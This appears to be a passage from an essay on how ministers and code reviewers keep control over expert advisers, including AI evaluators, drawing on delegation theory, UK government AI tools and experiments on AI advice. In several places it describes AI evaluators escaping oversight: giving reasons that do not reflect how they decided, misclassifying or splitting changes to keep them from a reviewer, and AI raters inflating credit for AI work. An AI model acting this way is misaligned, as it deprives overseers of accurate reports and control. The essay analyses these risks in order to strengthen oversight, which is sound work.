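Different officials make different mistakes. If a department gives every team the same AI evaluator, they all get the same weaknesses, and a second copy is a poor check on the first because the two will often miss the same faults. Schmitz and Bryson argue that widespread use of similar AI systems could also reduce the variety of moral outlooks in the civil service. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they say that civil servants with different outlooks correct one another, and that some of them will question an instruction or expose wrongdoing. With a uniform evaluator, two citizens with identical cases are more likely to be treated identically, and once someone has found an error, one correction can remove it everywhere. On balance, though, uniformity hurts a decision-maker who relies on disagreement among her advisers to learn that something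 is wrong.

A decision-maker can also have an AI evaluator judge the same work again with no memory of its first answer, which no official can do. If nine evaluations recommend approval and the tenth reports a serious fault, the reviewer knows which part of the code to read. She can also change one detail of the code and see whether the recommendation changes. If she removes the safeguard against double charging and the recommendation stays the same, the safeguard had no effect on it. Baum and colleagues describe meaningful control partly in these terms, saying that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

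How much rerunning an AI check helps depends on who does it. Suppose a flawed submission fails the check in 80% of runs. An official who runs it five times and forwards only the best result has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. If the minister's own office ran it five times and required a pass every time, the same submission would get through about once in three thousand attempts. Neither would find a fault that the evaluator never detects, however many times they ran the check.

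An AI evaluator's speed helps the minister at first. Her officials took months over their submission, but an evaluator could comment on an early draft within minutes, while there was still time to consider other options. But the amount of work awaiting approval also grows. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to identify targets. With its help, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war. During the war with Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Commanders who receive so much more information each day have no more hours in which to judge it.

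Baum and colleagues give a more peaceful example, an AI secretary that sorts and answers dozens of letters an hour for a research leader. If the leader reviewed each action, she would lose the time she meant to save. If she looked only at overall patterns, she might discover a breach of confidence after the letter had been sent. The AI's speed therefore helps a decision-maker if she uses the time saved to examine a few important matters, but hurts her if her organisation uses it to send her more approvals.

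### Stated reasons and the supplier behind them

An AI evaluator usually gives reasons for its verdict, but nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached that verdict. It generates the explanation as text, much as it generates the verdict, and a convincing explanation can accompany a recommendation that depended on something else. Officials rationalise too, but a minister can question an official about what he knew and when, and can check his answer against his colleagues' memories and the department's files. Wuttke and colleagues note that even trained administrators often cannot follow how a complex model produces its outputs.

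The difference matters less when a reason is a claim about the work itself. If an AI evaluator reports that a particular line of code charges the customer twice, the reviewer can check the line without knowing whether that was what led the evaluator to object. She does need to know what led to its recommendation if she wants to predict what it will do next time. An evaluator that recommended approval because a change was well formatted, but gave the passing tests as its reason, could later recommend a well-formatted change with serious faults. Its reasons are therefore useful to her as claims she can check against the work, but they can mislead her if she takes them as an account of how it reached its judgement.

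Finally, a department employs its own officials, but it usually rents its AI from a company that can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the product. *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*, a Guardian report copied on News Sniffer, says a freedom of information request revealed that three British government tools, Consult, Lex and Parlex, ran on OpenAI's GPT models. Schmitz and Bryson warn that the supplier of a system a government depends on could go bankrupt, lose interest, or use the dependence for blackmail. They add that a system may favour its provider's interests.

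This nearly always hurts the decision-maker, because somebody else knows the expert better than she does and decides how it works. She can limit the damage by staying able to switch experts. According to the government's record, DSIT's *Redbox*, a tool for civil servants, gave users access to several language models in one place, and the team behind it had one large account with the providers instead of many small ones. That probably made administration easier and may have strengthened the team's bargaining position, but a dispute over that one account could have affected every user.

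### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Many people fear that a human who receives a computer's recommendation will simply follow it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that decision-makers may also follow the computer's advice to try to reduce their own responsibility.

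Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested the fear that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about teachers' performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, but the participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. However, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice was algorithmic or human. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. It took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities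 had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the officials may have been unusually alert to the danger.

Police officers were similarly selective in an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). They trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Officers like these might catch a faulty recommendation, but they would also ignore a sound one that contradicted them, so they keep real authority while the AI corrects very few of their mistakes.

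In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

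After receiving advice, the public changed 23% of their answers and the cadets 14%. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference. Among the public, the switching rates were 12.1% for AI advice and 11.1% for human advice. Among the cadets, they were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. (These rates are about half the overall ones, apparently because they use a different denominator.) In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to such errors. They suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

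Another explanation is that the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. People have more reason to take advice when they are guessing than when they can do the task. If this explains the result, the experiment supports Weber more than it supports courses on AI, because the people who knew the subject were less easily swayed. AI also became far more familiar in the three years between the surveys, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

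The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when they read that testing was still going on (4.6%), although the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, which it might be outside the laboratory, where tested systems ought to be better. But a single sentence about testing was enough to change what the cadets did, and a supplier could write such a sentence about any product.

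Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress. They also cite Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Similarly, Aghion and Tirole's principal studies less because her adviser is good.

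None of these experiments asked people to approve something they could not have examined themselves. Each aircraft had three features to check, while the payments change has twelve thousand lines. The harder rounds at West Point came closest, because the researchers hid one of the three features completely. They left those rounds out of their error analysis because nobody could have checked the advice. A reviewer with one page and two open files is in much the same position as participants in those rounds, so the modest error rates from the easier rounds may understate her risk of error.

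To study how citizens feel when their government hands work to AI, Wuttke and colleagues had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare approvals and risk assessments for bail. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it with real benefits. Compared with the human version, the AI version raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the feeling of having lost control by 0.36 points. Other participants read about the benefits together with one risk: that government would come to depend on AI, that nobody could effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it made them. Whichever risk they read about, their feeling of lost control averaged about 5.4, compared with 4.14 for the human version, and their trust was lower than for the human version.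 Between 66% and 71% of them wanted the state to use less AI.

The participants answered straight after reading a paragraph about the risk, which probably enlarged the effect. Their answers also cannot show whether anyone in government had lost control. But people who read only about the benefits saw no warning, and they still felt less in control of the government, even though they trusted it more. A minister who introduces AI successfully might therefore see her department's reputation improve while the public becomes less sure that she makes the decisions.

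### AI in the British government's briefing chain

In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, developed the tools and named them after the fictional official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*, as UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service* reported. In the programme, Sir Humphrey usually gets the better of his minister.

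Consult sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes, so it affects what a minister hears about public opinion. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* reports an F1 score of 0.76 in the first live evaluation. An F1 score combines the share of the tool's labels that human reviewers agreed with and the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.76 would mean that about a quarter of the labels on each side had no match. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports scores of 0.79 and 0.82 in a later evaluation, on responses to the Independent Water Commission. These scores measure agreement with people, so they would not reveal mistakes that people and the tool both make.

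DSIT says that officials will always review the themes and how Consult has sorted the responses. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* gives a median review time of 23 seconds per response. One official would therefore need about eight weeks of full-time work to review 50,000 responses, so a department in a hurry will be tempted to review only some of them. The more serious danger is that Consult misses a theme entirely. The minister won't notice the omission, and an official who checks whether each response fits the listed themes may not notice it either.

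Redbox helped officials summarise policy and prepare briefings. Parallel Parliament reports that in tests with 282 users, 89% appeared to save time, and the median saving on the task they used it for most was two hours a week. These figures don't measure whether the briefings became more accurate. Parlex searched and analysed decades of parliamentary debates, and the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* describes pilots of it in November 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports a letter in which the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee that his department had closed both pilots. He wrote that widely available products had overtaken several of the closed tools. Development of Consult continues.

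Minute, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, cut the time it took to finish the minutes of a one-hour meeting by an hour, according to Parallel Parliament. The UK government tried it with 400 users in 22 local authorities, then released its code for other public bodies. Global Government Forum does not list it among the closed pilots, but its absence from that list does not show how many people still use it.

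The tool most like an AI evaluator is DBT Assist, which grew out of Redbox at the Department for Business and Trade. When i.AI retired the Redbox code in December 2025, the department kept its own heavily altered version and renamed it DBT Assist (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). The tool's Submissions Checker criticises the argument and evidence in papers for ministers before officials send them. The department has since changed its name, and Apolitical's *DBT Assist* still lists checking submissions as one of the tool's functions.

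One policy adviser called the checker "an independent pair of eyes" and said it helped officials avoid having papers returned for correction. Ministers benefit if this means officials fix real weaknesses before submitting. But a muddled argument is one of the few signs a busy minister has that officials haven't thought a proposal through. If the checker helps them tidy the argument without improving the policy, she loses that sign. Dennen and Chernbumroong report the adviser's praise but give no figures on how many real faults the checker finds or misses. The officials who write the submissions also run the checker, so they can revise and rerun until the criticisms stop. A minister who wanted the checker to help her would ask for its criticisms of the first draft.

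### When an AI rates AI work

AI systems now also evaluate the work of other AI systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

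Anthropic's managers, who decide how closely to supervise Claude, might act on that figure, as might governments considering whether to regulate such research. Outsiders would need Anthropic's internal records to recalculate it, much as Prussian politicians would have needed the census files. Anthropic also built the rater and the system whose work it rates. If Anthropic's models tend to give Claude too much credit for work that researchers shaped, the 26% is too high, and a second Claude model might well repeat the error.

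The rise is more believable than the level. A rater equally generous in both months would exaggerate both figures but could hardly produce so large an increase by itself. That reasoning fails if the company changed the rating model or its instructions between the two months, or if Claude's reports of its own work became more persuasive. People who built neither model could check the AI's ratings by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing them first.

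## Deciding what to delegate and on what terms

A decision-maker settles much of her control over an expert before he starts work. She chooses which questions to decide herself and which to leave to him. Somebody also chooses, often without discussion, which options she will see and what will happen if she refuses them.

### Advice or delegation

An expert who knows that someone else will make the decision has a reason to shade his advice. Keeping a decision and asking for advice can therefore be less safe than it looks compared with delegating, even though the decision-maker can always ignore the advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information still reaches the decision-maker.

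Suppose a minister must set the size of a grant programme on a scale from 0 to 1. The right size depends on local need, which her official knows exactly. She knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She wants the programme to match the need, and she knows he wants it 0.05 larger. She cannot verify what he tells her, and he faces no penalty for lying. Her loss is the square of the gap between the programme's size and the need.

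If she believed an exact figure, he would add 0.05 to it. If she expected that and subtracted 0.05, he would add 0.10, and so on, so she cannot rely on any exact figure. A vaguer report can be believable. Suppose he says only that need is low, medium or high, with boundaries at 0.13 and 0.47. She responds with the middle of the range he names, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. When need is right at the lower boundary, he would like about 0.18, halfway between 0.07 and 0.30, so he gains nothing by saying "medium" instead of "low". Below that point he prefers "low", and above it "medium". The same holds at 0.47.

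Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 0.20, four times his bias, so that exaggerating would take the programme further than even he wants. Four ranges would need a scale at least 1.2 long, so he can credibly send at most three messages.

With these three messages, her expected loss is 0.016. If she let him decide, he would overshoot by 0.05 every time and her loss would be 0.0025, less than a sixth as much. He would be better off too. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for this case. With N messages and a bias of b, the decision-maker's expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 if the expert advises and b² if the expert decides.

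| Expert's bias | Most messages he can credibly send | Expected loss with advice | Expected loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

A single message carries no information, so in the last row she decides in ignorance, which is still better than letting the expert decide. In this example, delegation is better whenever the expert can tell her anything useful. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that the decision-maker does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of aims is large compared with her uncertainty.

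The figures for advice are also the best she can hope for. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that models of this kind always allow less informative outcomes too, including one in which the expert's advice is uninformative and the decision-maker ignores it. Neither has a reason to change alone, because she would learn nothing by listening and he can't influence her while she ignores him.

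A minister in this model therefore cannot justify keeping the decision by claiming that it will turn out better. She may have other reasons to keep it, since she has to answer for the programme in parliament and voters did not elect her official. She may also doubt the model's assumption that she knows his bias. If there were one chance in ten that his bias was 0.40 rather than 0.05, her expected loss from letting him decide would rise from 0.0025 to 0.018. Advice from an official that biased would be worth less too, but if she had kept the decision she could at least refuse an absurd proposal.

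The result also depends on the expert already knowing the answer. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert first chooses what to investigate. If he will make the decision, he finds out what suits him best. If he must persuade someone else, who will discount advice that reflects his own interests, he may do better to gather information useful to both of them. The paper identifies conditions in which he does so, and in which the decision-maker does better to take his advice than to delegate the decision to him.

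### When the answer is yes or no

Someone reviewing a change to a computer program can only approve or reject it, whereas someone choosing a programme's size has many options. According to *Accept or Reject*, when an uninformed decision-maker can only approve or reject, taking an expert's advice leads to the same outcome as delegating the decision to him. The expert recommends some poor projects, but enough good ones that the decision-maker does best to approve everything he recommends.

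For example, suppose changes vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the reviewer wants to approve only those above 50. An evaluator recommends everything above 40. The recommended changes average 70, so she is right to approve them all if she knows nothing else, although she would have rejected one in six if she had known their quality. The same changes would go through if the evaluator released them without asking her. Her approval affects the outcome only when she has some information of her own.

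She can get some by asking for a quality estimate beside each recommendation, which would let her draw the line at 50 herself. A biased official would inflate his estimates, but an AI evaluator might not. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by putting eight language models in the expert's place. They told each model the true value, how much higher it should want the decision-maker's choice to be, and how it would be scored, then asked for a message. They collected 39,569 messages and left one model out of the pooled results because too many of its replies broke the required format.

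The models mostly reported the true value plus their own bias, rather than a vague range. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of the figures were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (a message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals everything), the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, while the theory allowed between 0.18 and 0.53. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own score.

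A decision-maker who knows that her adviser always adds 0.05 can subtract it. Her loss would then be close to zero, compared with 0.0025 if she let the adviser decide, so she should keep the decision. The case for keeping it is stronger with an AI evaluator than with an official, because overruling an AI evaluator doesn't reduce its effort.

The experiment made it easy to correct for a model's bias, though, because the bias was a single number that never changed within a test, and the simulated decision-maker learned to interpret the messages from many cases with known answers. Being vague would not have helped a model against such a decision-maker, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, so the results cannot show what the models would do where vagueness did help. Once they were given the number of ranges to use, four of the models, all of which reason at length before answering, produced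 the ranges the theory predicts in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. A reviewer who wants to subtract her evaluator's bias first has to measure it on changes whose quality someone has established independently.

### One proposal and a fallback

Even if the minister knows everything her official knows, he can still get something close to what he wants by controlling which proposals she considers. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) showed this for spending proposals that voters could only accept or reject.

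The minister wants a budget of 5 and the official wants 9. Each judges a budget only by its distance from the one they want. The official makes one proposal, which the minister can accept or reject but not amend. If she rejects it, a fallback budget takes effect.

If the fallback is 0, rejection leaves her 5 away from her ideal of 5, so she would accept anything up to 10. The official proposes 9 and gets all he wants. If the fallback is 3, she will accept nothing above 7, so he proposes 7. If it is 5, she will accept only 5. She already has the information in all three cases, so more of it would not help her. Raising the fallback from 0 to 3 brings the budget two points closer to what she wants, even though the fallback never takes effect.

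A minister can therefore gain more from changing the fallback than from another week of study. If a programme's funding lapses entirely when she refuses to renew it, she might persuade parliament to let last year's budget continue for six months. She could also win the right to amend proposals, which would give her 5 whatever the fallback. The right to ask for another proposal also helps if she has time to use it. A minister who receives a submission the evening before a legal deadline has none of these options.

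If the reviewer rejects a change, her usual fallback is to keep running the old program. That is fine if the old program works. But if criminals are exploiting a flaw in it, almost any change that fixes the flaw is better than refusing, even one that adds eight thousand unnecessary lines. She could improve her fallback by having a colleague prepare a small emergency repair, which would let her reject the large change without leaving the flaw unfixed.

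Whoever designs an AI evaluation system has to choose what happens after a rejection. The system might return the work to the AI that produced it, pass it to another person, or release it after 24 hours unless somebody intervenes. If the work goes back to the AI, the reviewer may face a fifth version at seven in the evening and approve it because she wants to go home. If it is released after 24 hours, doing nothing amounts to approval. The reviewer will also let through changes she mildly dislikes if agreeing with the evaluator takes one click and disagreeing requires a page of justification, just as a poor fallback makes the minister accept a budget of 7. Asking for one sentence in either case would make the burdens equal.

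A better fallback has a drawback when the decision-maker is poorly informed. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik consider an expert who agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best but is keener than she is to see some project go ahead. If the best project looks unimpressive, he may recommend one that looks better, because he fears that she will otherwise choose the fallback. A more attractive fallback strengthens that fear. The paper lists making the fallback less valuable as one possible remedy, the opposite of the lesson from the budget example. The two are compatible because the effect of a better fallback depends on what the decision-maker knows: it helps her if she can judge the proposals, but may reduce the quality of the proposals she receives if she cannot.

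### Option papers

Officials usually send a minister several options, but this often leaves the minister with no more choice than a single proposal would. Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, described a standard device in his memoir *White House Years* (1979), in which a department offers several choices, only one of them acceptable, and puts that one in the middle. In his mock example, the president's choices were "nuclear war, present policy, or surrender".

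In the budget example, where the fallback is 0, the official could offer the minister 0, 9 and 15. She wants 5, so she picks 9, as she would have if he had offered only 9. The extra options give her no real choice. She can ask for 5 if she knows it is possible, but in most real decisions the missing option isn't a number, and she may never think of it.

Kissinger was caricaturing the practice, and he had an interest in doing so. Under Nixon he chaired the committee that reviewed papers before they reached the National Security Council, so he took over much of the agenda control that he accused the departments of abusing. His account of the method is still believable, since British officials whom Page and Jenkins interviewed decades later also admitted that some of their alternatives might be straw men. A president who has a different adviser choose which options he sees may get better options,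 but he still relies on an adviser to choose them.

An AI evaluator often judges only the change in front of it and shows the reviewer no alternatives, so she can't tell from its report whether a two-hundred-line change would have worked as well as the twelve-thousand-line one. She can instruct it to describe the smallest change that would meet the need and what would happen if the team did nothing. She should then check that the options differ in a way she cares about, for example by asking which of her colleagues would choose each one and why. If they would all choose the same option, she still has only one real proposal.

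Park (2026) warns in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers still sign off on the decisions. A reviewer who starts from the evaluator's list will probably choose from that list. She can reduce this danger by writing down what a good solution would look like before she opens the evaluation, so that she has something to compare it with.

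### Reserved decisions

Few decision-makers keep every decision or hand over every one, and Aghion and Tirole observe that an organisation can split the right to decide in many ways between these extremes. Company directors run most of the business, but shareholders keep the right to decide on mergers, changes to the company's charter, matters where the directors have a conflict of interest, and who the directors are. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes sense to hand over a decision that matters more to the agent than to the principal. The decisions that shareholders keep fit the same reasoning in reverse, since they involve large, lasting changes or cases where the directors' wishes are most likely to differ from the shareholders' own.

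*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that people giving work to an AI system consider how bad a failure would be, how easily somebody can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. An email can be discarded only until it is sent. A mathematical proof that a computer can check needs much less trust than open-ended research. The reviewer could let the evaluator approve changes to the layout of a help page by itself, and decide herself on any change that moves customers' money or deletes their records.

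Such a list works only if the expert does not decide what belongs on it. An evaluator that decides which changes "affect payments" can keep a change from the reviewer by misclassifying it, and she will not know what she missed. A cruder rule is safer, and the team could, for example, send her every change to any file in the payments folder. She would waste some time on spelling corrections and might still miss a harmful change elsewhere in the program, but what she sees would not depend on the evaluator's judgement. An expert can also split one large change into ten small ones, each below the threshold for her attention, so the rule should count related changes together.

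A long list of reserved decisions brings back the problem of overload. If the reviewer reserves two hundred changes a week for herself but has time to understand perhaps five, a shorter list would give her more control.

### Detailed laws and written criteria

A legislature can also delegate a task but specify in detail how to do it. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), Huber and Shipan asked why some laws tell officials exactly what to do while others leave them free. They measured a law's detail by its length and compared laws on the same subject, including American states' laws on health care for the poor and parliamentary democracies' laws on employment. Legislators tended to write more detailed laws when they distrusted the executive, for example because another party controlled it. But they also needed the capacity to write such laws, and they had less reason to write them if they could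 correct officials later by other means.

Length is a rough measure, because a long law can consist largely of permissions. But the finding about capacity matters for anyone who hopes to control experts by writing rules. Legislators who lack the time and staff to understand a subject will struggle to write good instructions about it, so they depend on experts again, sometimes in the same department they want to constrain. A precise rule also prevents experts from using what they learn after it takes effect.

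A decision-maker can set some useful rules with very little knowledge. In the grant example, the minister knows only that her official wants slightly too much. If she let him choose any size up to 0.95, her expected loss would fall from 0.0025 to 0.0023. If his bias were 0.20 and the ceiling 0.80, it would fall from 0.040 to 0.029. She can set the ceiling without knowing the actual need in any particular case. Aghion and Tirole likewise mention rules that restrict a subordinate's possible actions as a way to raise congruence.

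An AI evaluator's written criteria limit its discretion, as a statute limits an official's. "Check that the code is good" leaves nearly everything to the system's judgment, while "reject any change that can charge a customer twice for one order" leaves much less. The reviewer or her employer should write the criteria for passing work. In practice, the people whose work the evaluator will judge often write them because they understand that work best, but they may leave out whatever they find tedious. If an AI system helps draft the criteria, the reviewer can reasonably accept its wording as long as she first lists the harms she wants to prevent and then checks that each has a criterion. Because nobody can foresee every fault, the instructions should also require the evaluator to report serious problems that no criterion covers.

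### Procedures

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that a legislature that cannot specify the right answer can still specify how officials must look for it. American agencies, for example, generally have to announce a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. These requirements are usually seen as protecting citizens from unfair treatment, but McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that they also protect politicians from surprise. An agency that must announce its plans cannot present Congress with a finished policy, and groups that object to the plans will tell Congress what is wrong with them.

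Procedures can also favour some outcomes over others. If a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, doubtful drugs stay off the market. They would be on sale if the regulator had to prove them harmful before banning them. Legislators can choose between these results without knowing anything about a particular drug. According to the paper, they choose procedures that will keep the agency favouring the groups they wanted to help, long after they have stopped paying attention.

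The case that procedures give control rests mainly on reasoning and examples, which are more convincing about how procedures could give control than about how much they do. An agency can publish a notice, collect ten thousand comments and still adopt the rule it had already drafted. Such empty compliance is harder when a requirement produces something outsiders can check.

The reviewer can also choose where to place the burden of proof. If her evaluator recommends approval whenever it finds no serious fault, a careless search makes approval more likely. She can shift the burden back by making approval depend on a test that she can run herself, as with double charging. The evaluator should list the files it did not examine, and her team's system should record the date of the evaluator's first verdict. Her team can make the evaluator's page due two days before the release, so that she still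 has time to ask for another design.

### Letting the expert act first

Under contingent delegation, the expert acts without asking and the decision-maker may reverse his decisions afterwards. She saves time on the many decisions she would have approved. She keeps less control when reversing a decision would be difficult or damaging for her.

Suppose the official can set the budget. He wants 9 and the minister wants 5. She can later change the budget to 5, but she minds the trouble of doing so as much as a budget two points away from what she wants. He will choose 7, because she would reverse anything higher but accept 7. If she minded the trouble as much as a gap of four points or more, he could choose 9, and if reversing him were no trouble, he would have to choose 5.

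British ministers make a good deal of law on similar terms. Under the negative procedure, a minister's regulation becomes or remains law unless either House of Parliament objects, normally within forty days. The House of Commons did not annul a single one in the four decades after 1979. As with the rarely punished Federal Trade Commission, ministers may have avoided regulations the Commons would reject. But a government usually controls the majority in the Commons and much of its timetable, so members found it hard to reverse a regulation whatever they thought of it. The right to reverse is probably a weaker check here than the formal procedure suggests.

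Software teams can make changes much easier to reverse. They can release the payments change to 1% of customers, watch for problems, and restore the old version within minutes if they find any. The evaluator could then approve many changes without waiting for the reviewer. But restoring the old version does not refund customers whom the new one charged twice, and the reviewer can reverse a change only if she learns of the problem in time. Reversal also gets harder as other programmers build on the new version. Her right to reverse therefore needs a deadline, and somebody has to watch for failures until it passes.

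A veto before the decision has drawbacks that a right to reverse it afterwards may share. Dessein found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. This is probably because an official who fears refusal proposes what the principal will accept, so she learns less about what he knows. An AI evaluator that behaved like the models in the cheap-talk experiment would report the same thing with or without her veto, so she would lose little by keeping it.

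Some decisions allow a compromise between accepting and rejecting the AI's recommendation. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes taking a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process. If the AI recommends investing 9 million and the validated process recommends 3 million, an organisation that weights them equally invests 6 million. The organisation changes the weight as evidence about the AI's reliability accumulates. Dixon's rule bases the weight mainly on measured reliability and risk, and does not treat the AI's stated confidence as a reason for trust.

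In simulations, Dixon found that this adjustable rule scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the established method did better. Dixon designed the score used in the comparison, so the result shows only that the adjustable rule can work by that measure. The idea suits budgets and investments better than code, because a change to a payments system can't be half released. But it also means that the organisation has to keep its fallback in working order. A team that stops using its old method and forgets how has unintentionally made the AI's advice harder to reject.

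### Limits the supplier has already set

When the expert is a commercial AI system, the company that trained it has already set some of its terms. The discussion so far has assumed that the decision-maker can set them. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes three levels: the supplier trains the system, the organisation that buys it writes instructions, and the individual user asks questions. The organisation cannot undo choices the supplier made in training. Park calls the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce its "behavioural feasible set".

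To see how wide this range is, Park wrote twenty business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests of a food product show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either continue production with monitoring or halt production and find the source. In every dilemma, the first option served a commercial aim and the second matched values that suppliers train into their systems, such as safety, honesty and privacy. Park presented each dilemma in four versions, one neutral and the others adding shareholder pressure, a financial crisis or competition from rivals. Each of four models answered every version fifty times, giving 4,000 answers per model.

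Two of these were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The other two were versions of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, one before and one after training to follow instructions and respect its developer's values. Park counted how often pressure made a model favour the first option when it had initially favoured the second.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the second option | Reversals under pressure |
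|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama after this training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The denominators differ because each model faced three kinds of pressure in each dilemma that counted. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%.

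Park also gives a formula for predicting this rigidity from a model's neutral answers. If the model chooses the second option with probability p, the smallest shift that makes it indifferent, on a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is ½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))). This is 0.51 when p is 0.90 and 1.61 when p is 0.99. The trained Llama model behaved roughly as the formula suggests. It reversed in two of the four dilemmas that needed the smallest shifts, and in none of the seven where it had chosen the second option all fifty times.

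In a second experiment, the two Llama versions each ranked five groups in eight business decisions, giving 400 rankings per version. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards the figures were 28% and 42%. Training changed which groups the model favoured but left its average weights almost as unequal, with their total distance from equal weighting falling only from 0.316 to 0.300.

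The reversal rates are hard to interpret, partly because the untrained Llama model was often close to choosing at random. In the ten dilemmas that counted, it chose the second option 58% of the time on average, so chance alone could have produced some of the reversals. A low rate can also be desirable, because Park's pressures were more often a motive for choosing the first option than evidence that it was right. Many managers would want an adviser that still recommends finding the source of contamination when shareholders are impatient, since impatience does not make the food safer.

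Park concludes that better instructions cannot solve the problem, but the experiments used deliberately simple instructions and did not test whether a company could get a different recommendation by explaining its legal duties or giving detailed criteria. The experiments do show that systems from different suppliers respond differently to the same pressure, and that a buyer cannot assume either system will share the organisation's priorities.

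An organisation can run a similar test before it buys a system. It can write up twenty decisions from its own work, including some where it knows that unusual facts justify an unusual answer, and see whether the system changes its recommendation when those facts appear. Park advises repeating such tests after every update. If the system can't adjust its recommendations to such facts, the organisation can still use it to find faults, but should not let it rank the options.

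Some organisations may prefer an AI whose position is fixed. Park suggests that managers who disagree about safety and speed, or about whose interests come first, might hand the question to an AI because it rules out certain answers and spares them an argument. They would then be delegating the decisions they most need to make for themselves, and after a few years they might have little practice in making them.

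## Setting experts against one another

A ruler who cannot check what one expert tells him can ask other experts to check it. Weber thought early modern princes did this through permanent councils, which he called collegiate bodies. The prince presided, in fact or as a formal fiction. The expert responsible for the matter presented a written position, the other members voted and gave their reasons, and the prince approved or rejected the result by edict. In Roth and Wittich's translation, the ruler "keeps one expert in check by others", hoping to get the whole picture and avoid being talked into an arbitrary decision.

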